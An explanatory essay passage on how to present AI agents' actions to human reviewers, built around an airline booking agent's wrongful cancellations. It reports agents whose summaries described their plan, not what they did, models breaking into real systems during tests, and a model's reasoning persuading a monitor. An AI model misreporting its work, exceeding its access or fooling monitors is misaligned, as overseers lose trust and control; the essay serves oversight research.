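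In both studies, leaving out causes did more harm than leaving out detail. The studies appear to disagree about soundness because they use the word differently. In the music study, the unsound explanation was a rule that the program didn't use. In the vehicle study, an unsound explanation such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" was true but less specific. The airline can probably shorten each reason for a reader who knows the business, but it shouldn't drop a reason or replace it with a neater but false one.

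### When more detail hides a mistake

The best evidence that detail can do harm comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants either could or couldn't see how it calculated the price. Every version predicted the same prices, so only the presentation differed.

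Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the model badly mispriced two odd ones, including one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its big mistakes than people who couldn't.

The effect appeared again when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels. It didn't appear in a third experiment, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model. In the fourth, it disappeared for people who got a message saying the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the extra information distracted people from the apartment itself, although some may also have stuck too closely to their own guess about what the model would say.

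The later experiments suggest two easy remedies. The shift manager could read the passenger's message and decide what the passenger is asking for before seeing what the agent did. The report could also list anything unusual about the booking.

Time pressure makes overload worse. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a screen for supervising several search drones at once. When 26 students tried an early version, 83% couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers then changed the screen so that it showed a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in a decision was low.

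They tested the new version on 78 people recruited online, each of whom watched a video of about 90 seconds. When two events coincided, 64% understood both with brief explanations, and 48% did with detailed ones. The participants were spread over five videos, so that gap amounts to only a few people, but it is consistent with their most common complaint, which was that things happened too fast.

Hiding detail when a drone's confidence is high is risky because the drone can still be wrong. In one video, a drone reported mist with high confidence when there was none, so the screen gave no details. Only two of seven drone experts noticed the mistake. In another video, five of the seven accepted a drone's report of a person who wasn't there. The booking agent might also have had high confidence that neither traveller would fly.

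More explanation can also make people doubt a system that is working properly. Winikoff had 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations of what the machines did, another got contrastive explanations, which cover only why the machine did one thing rather than another, and a third got none. Median trust in the robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. In two of the six scenarios, people who got the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who got none.

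The agents in these scenarios behaved sensibly, so more trust was the better result. A short answer that raises trust in a faulty agent would be harmful, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

### Reviewing what an agent did

People who review the work of agents built on language models face long traces and mistakes that often look like success. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

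In the first study, people reviewed the agent's ordinary trace, which lists each step along with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of the people whose agent did this noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

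The second study compared three ways of condensing a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text described the answer and linked each claim to a screenshot. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met and which assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
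| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But when people explained why they accepted wrong answers, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart shows little besides the process, and an agent can follow a sensible plan but carry out one of its steps badly. The booking agent's actions that night would look fine on a flowchart: read the message, look up the booking, cancel, refund, confirm.

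The display in the last study combined the checklist with the full trace and linked the two. People who correctly spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with this display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was about the same (77% compared with 73%). But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The checklist's green ticks may be part of the reason, because they followed the agent's own account of which requirements it had met.

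People catch a mistake much more easily when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective but able to pass a set of hidden checks, or defective in a way that visibly failed them. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. When the faulty code passed, they often missed the defect while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem or misread the evidence when they saw it.

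Interviews with 12 other people suggest why. They kept prompting agents and approving their commands, sometimes without reading them, and mainly checked whether the result seemed to work. Some did this on purpose for unimportant tasks. Others realised it only later, including one who started checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

The booking agent's mistake was easy to miss because every tool worked, the refund went through and the email was polite. This may be typical of serious mistakes. Mittal and colleagues found that the failures that experienced users rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The report has to direct the manager to such cases because nothing else will draw attention to them.

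### A rule for choosing what to show

People tend to read an explanation only if they expect the benefit to exceed the effort, according to a theory that Kulesza and colleagues draw on. Whoever writes the report can apply the same test on the reader's behalf. An item belongs in the report if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that reading the item changes the reader's decision, L is the loss that the change would avoid, and c is the cost of reading it.

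Suppose the airline's agent took 400 actions in a night, the shift manager has ten minutes to review them, and the manager's time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second.

| Kind of action | Number | p | L | p × L | Time to read one | Cost of reading one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 300 | 0.0001 | $20 | $0.002 | 5 seconds | $0.05 |
| Routine emails | 70 | 0.002 | $20 | $0.04 | 10 seconds | $0.10 |
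| Small refunds | 18 | 0.01 | $60 | $0.60 | 15 seconds | $0.15 |
| Cancellations the passenger confirmed | 8 | 0.01 | $600 | $6 | 20 seconds | $0.20 |
| Cancellations nobody confirmed | 4 | 0.25 | $600 | $150 | 60 seconds | $0.60 |

The look-ups and emails fail the test, which leaves 30 items. Reading those takes 670 seconds, 70 more than the manager has. When time is short, reading one item means skipping another, so a second is worth more than the manager's wage. The report should therefore rank items by p × L per second of reading. That puts the unconfirmed cancellations first ($2.50 a second), followed by the confirmed ones ($0.30) and the refunds ($0.04). In ten minutes, the manager can read all 12 cancellations and 13 of the 18 refunds.

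On these figures, reading the 25 items avoids an expected loss of about $656. Reading all 400 would take 48 minutes. If the manager started at the top of the log and stopped after ten minutes, they would cover about a fifth of it and avoid about $138, assuming each kind of action was spread evenly over the night.

The hardest number to estimate is p. It is lower than the chance that the agent made a mistake, because the reader also has to notice the mistake and act on it, so p also depends on how the report words the item. A manager who reads "Cancelled booking, refunded $340" has no reason to object, but will easily see the problem if the report puts the passenger's question about options next to the cancellation. Past reviews are the best source for p, since the airline can count how often managers changed something after reading each kind of item.

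L changes with time. Catching a wrongly cancelled seat is most useful before somebody else buys it, so the same cancellation may belong at the top at 6 a.m. and much lower by noon. Repeated items also lose value. If the first two unconfirmed cancellations persuade the manager to stop the agent, a third adds little to that decision, though each passenger still needs an answer.

A weakness of the rule is that nobody learns whether the hidden items are harmless. The airline could drop two refunds from the list and use the time to check three randomly chosen emails a day, or more than 1,000 a year. If p for emails is 0.002, the manager should find about two that need action. If they find twenty, the report should include emails.

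### Summary, exceptions and full trace

A layered report lets different readers stop at different depths. For the night in the example, it could have three layers:

- **Summary:** The agent took 400 actions, including 12 cancellations and 18 small refunds. Nobody confirmed four of the cancellations. Staff can still reverse all four.
- **Exceptions:** For each of the four, the passenger's words, what the agent did, the rule it may have broken, and how long the seat can be recovered.
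- **Full trace:** Every message, tool call and result, with a link from each exception to the entries behind it.

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asked for an overview from which they could go down to the details. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment in which people who could reveal a detailed explanation step by step took in considerably more of it than people who got only a summary, yet reported a similar mental load. People who got all the detail at once didn't consistently give better critiques than those who got a summary.

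The drawback of layers is that most readers stop at the top one, which gives great power to whoever writes it, often the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message recovered about a fifth of the kinds of action in the log.

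A summary should leave out most actions, so the low share of actions mentioned isn't a fault in itself. The method also underestimates that share somewhat, because it matches each claim to at most one action, and "I ran the tests" may cover twenty. It is more worrying that the share was no higher in sessions where a person later had to correct the work. The further the agent's actions had departed from its original plan, the more closely its messages resembled that plan. Readers are therefore most likely to get a description of the plan when the agent didn't follow it.

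An agent can leave out a relevant event without trying to hide it. The booking agent took the message to mean that neither traveller would fly, so it saw the cancellation as routine. If the airline had asked it to list the night's exceptions, it would probably have left the cancellation out. The staff who wrote the agent's instructions, however, may have reasons to prefer a summary that makes those instructions look good.

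The airline should therefore set the rules for exceptions in advance and have a separate program apply them to the records. A rule such as "List every cancellation that no passenger message confirmed" works whatever the agent believed. Fixed rules can't catch every fault, though, because some bad choices break no rule. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) studies this problem for software agents. It aims to pick out the consequential decisions that a user should check, and its test set includes requirements the agent omitted and changes of meaning it didn't disclose.

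### Searching 481 million transcripts

Some records are so large that people cannot review even the exceptions. Anthropic faced this when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents.

The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to carry out the search, and the agent missed a group of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the organisation that was to investigate the incidents independently. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered this incident, because it wasn't in them.

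Anthropic then cast a much wider net, in two stages:

1. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work.

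The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search that missed one incident in three would still find all four about 20% of the time. The first stage could only pass on transcripts that showed the signs it was built to detect. The second depended on a language model's judgement, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that Mythos 5's reasoning could persuade a monitor that nothing real was at stake. A better test would hide a few hundred made-up incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many each stage flags.

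A smaller version would suit the airline. A program could pick out every action that moved money or gave up a seat, a model could compare each one with the passenger's request, and the manager could read the cases where they don't match. The program should err on the side of including too much, because a later stage can dismiss a harmless cancellation but can't check one that the program left out.

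### How to tell whether a report works

Asking readers whether they liked a report doesn't show whether it told them enough. People in the study of layered detail were more comfortable with summaries, but they may still have needed more detail. In Winikoff's experiment, contrastive explanations produced more trust, but people preferred them in only two of the six scenarios and preferred full ones in two others. Readers also struggle to say what is wrong with an explanation. When Kulesza and colleagues asked people to rate soundness and completeness separately on a 21-point scale, the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. Even people who had received the oversimplified rule rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete.

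Readers' behavior is better evidence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured whether people could predict a model's output, whether they followed it when it helped them to do so, and whether they caught its mistakes. A reader who did well on one measure could do badly on another, so the airline would need to test all three.

To test whether managers can predict the agent's behavior, it could show them a new message and ask what the agent will do. For example, a passenger might write that their companion has missed a connection and ask about the options. A manager who understood the explanation of the first mistake should expect the agent to cancel both seats, but one who learned only that "the agent misread a message about illness" might not.

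To test whether managers catch mistakes, the airline could plant some in copies of old reports. Suppose they catch 14 of 20 with a new layout and 9 of 20 with the old one. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 30, so the new layout may be no better. With 100 planted mistakes for each layout and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 13 points. Managers who know they are being tested will look harder than usual, so the airline would do better to slip a few false entries into ordinary morning reports and reveal them as soon as the manager has finished.

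To measure reliance, the airline needs both the share of the agent's good actions that the manager accepts and the share of its bad actions that the manager rejects. If the airline looked only at how often managers agreed with the agent, a report that persuaded them to approve everything would get a perfect score. The flowchart in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study came close to having this effect, since people judged 92% of the right answers correctly but only 39% of the wrong ones. The airline should also record how long each review takes and how confident the manager is. If confidence rises but the manager catches no more mistakes, the new report is worse than the old one, even if people like it.
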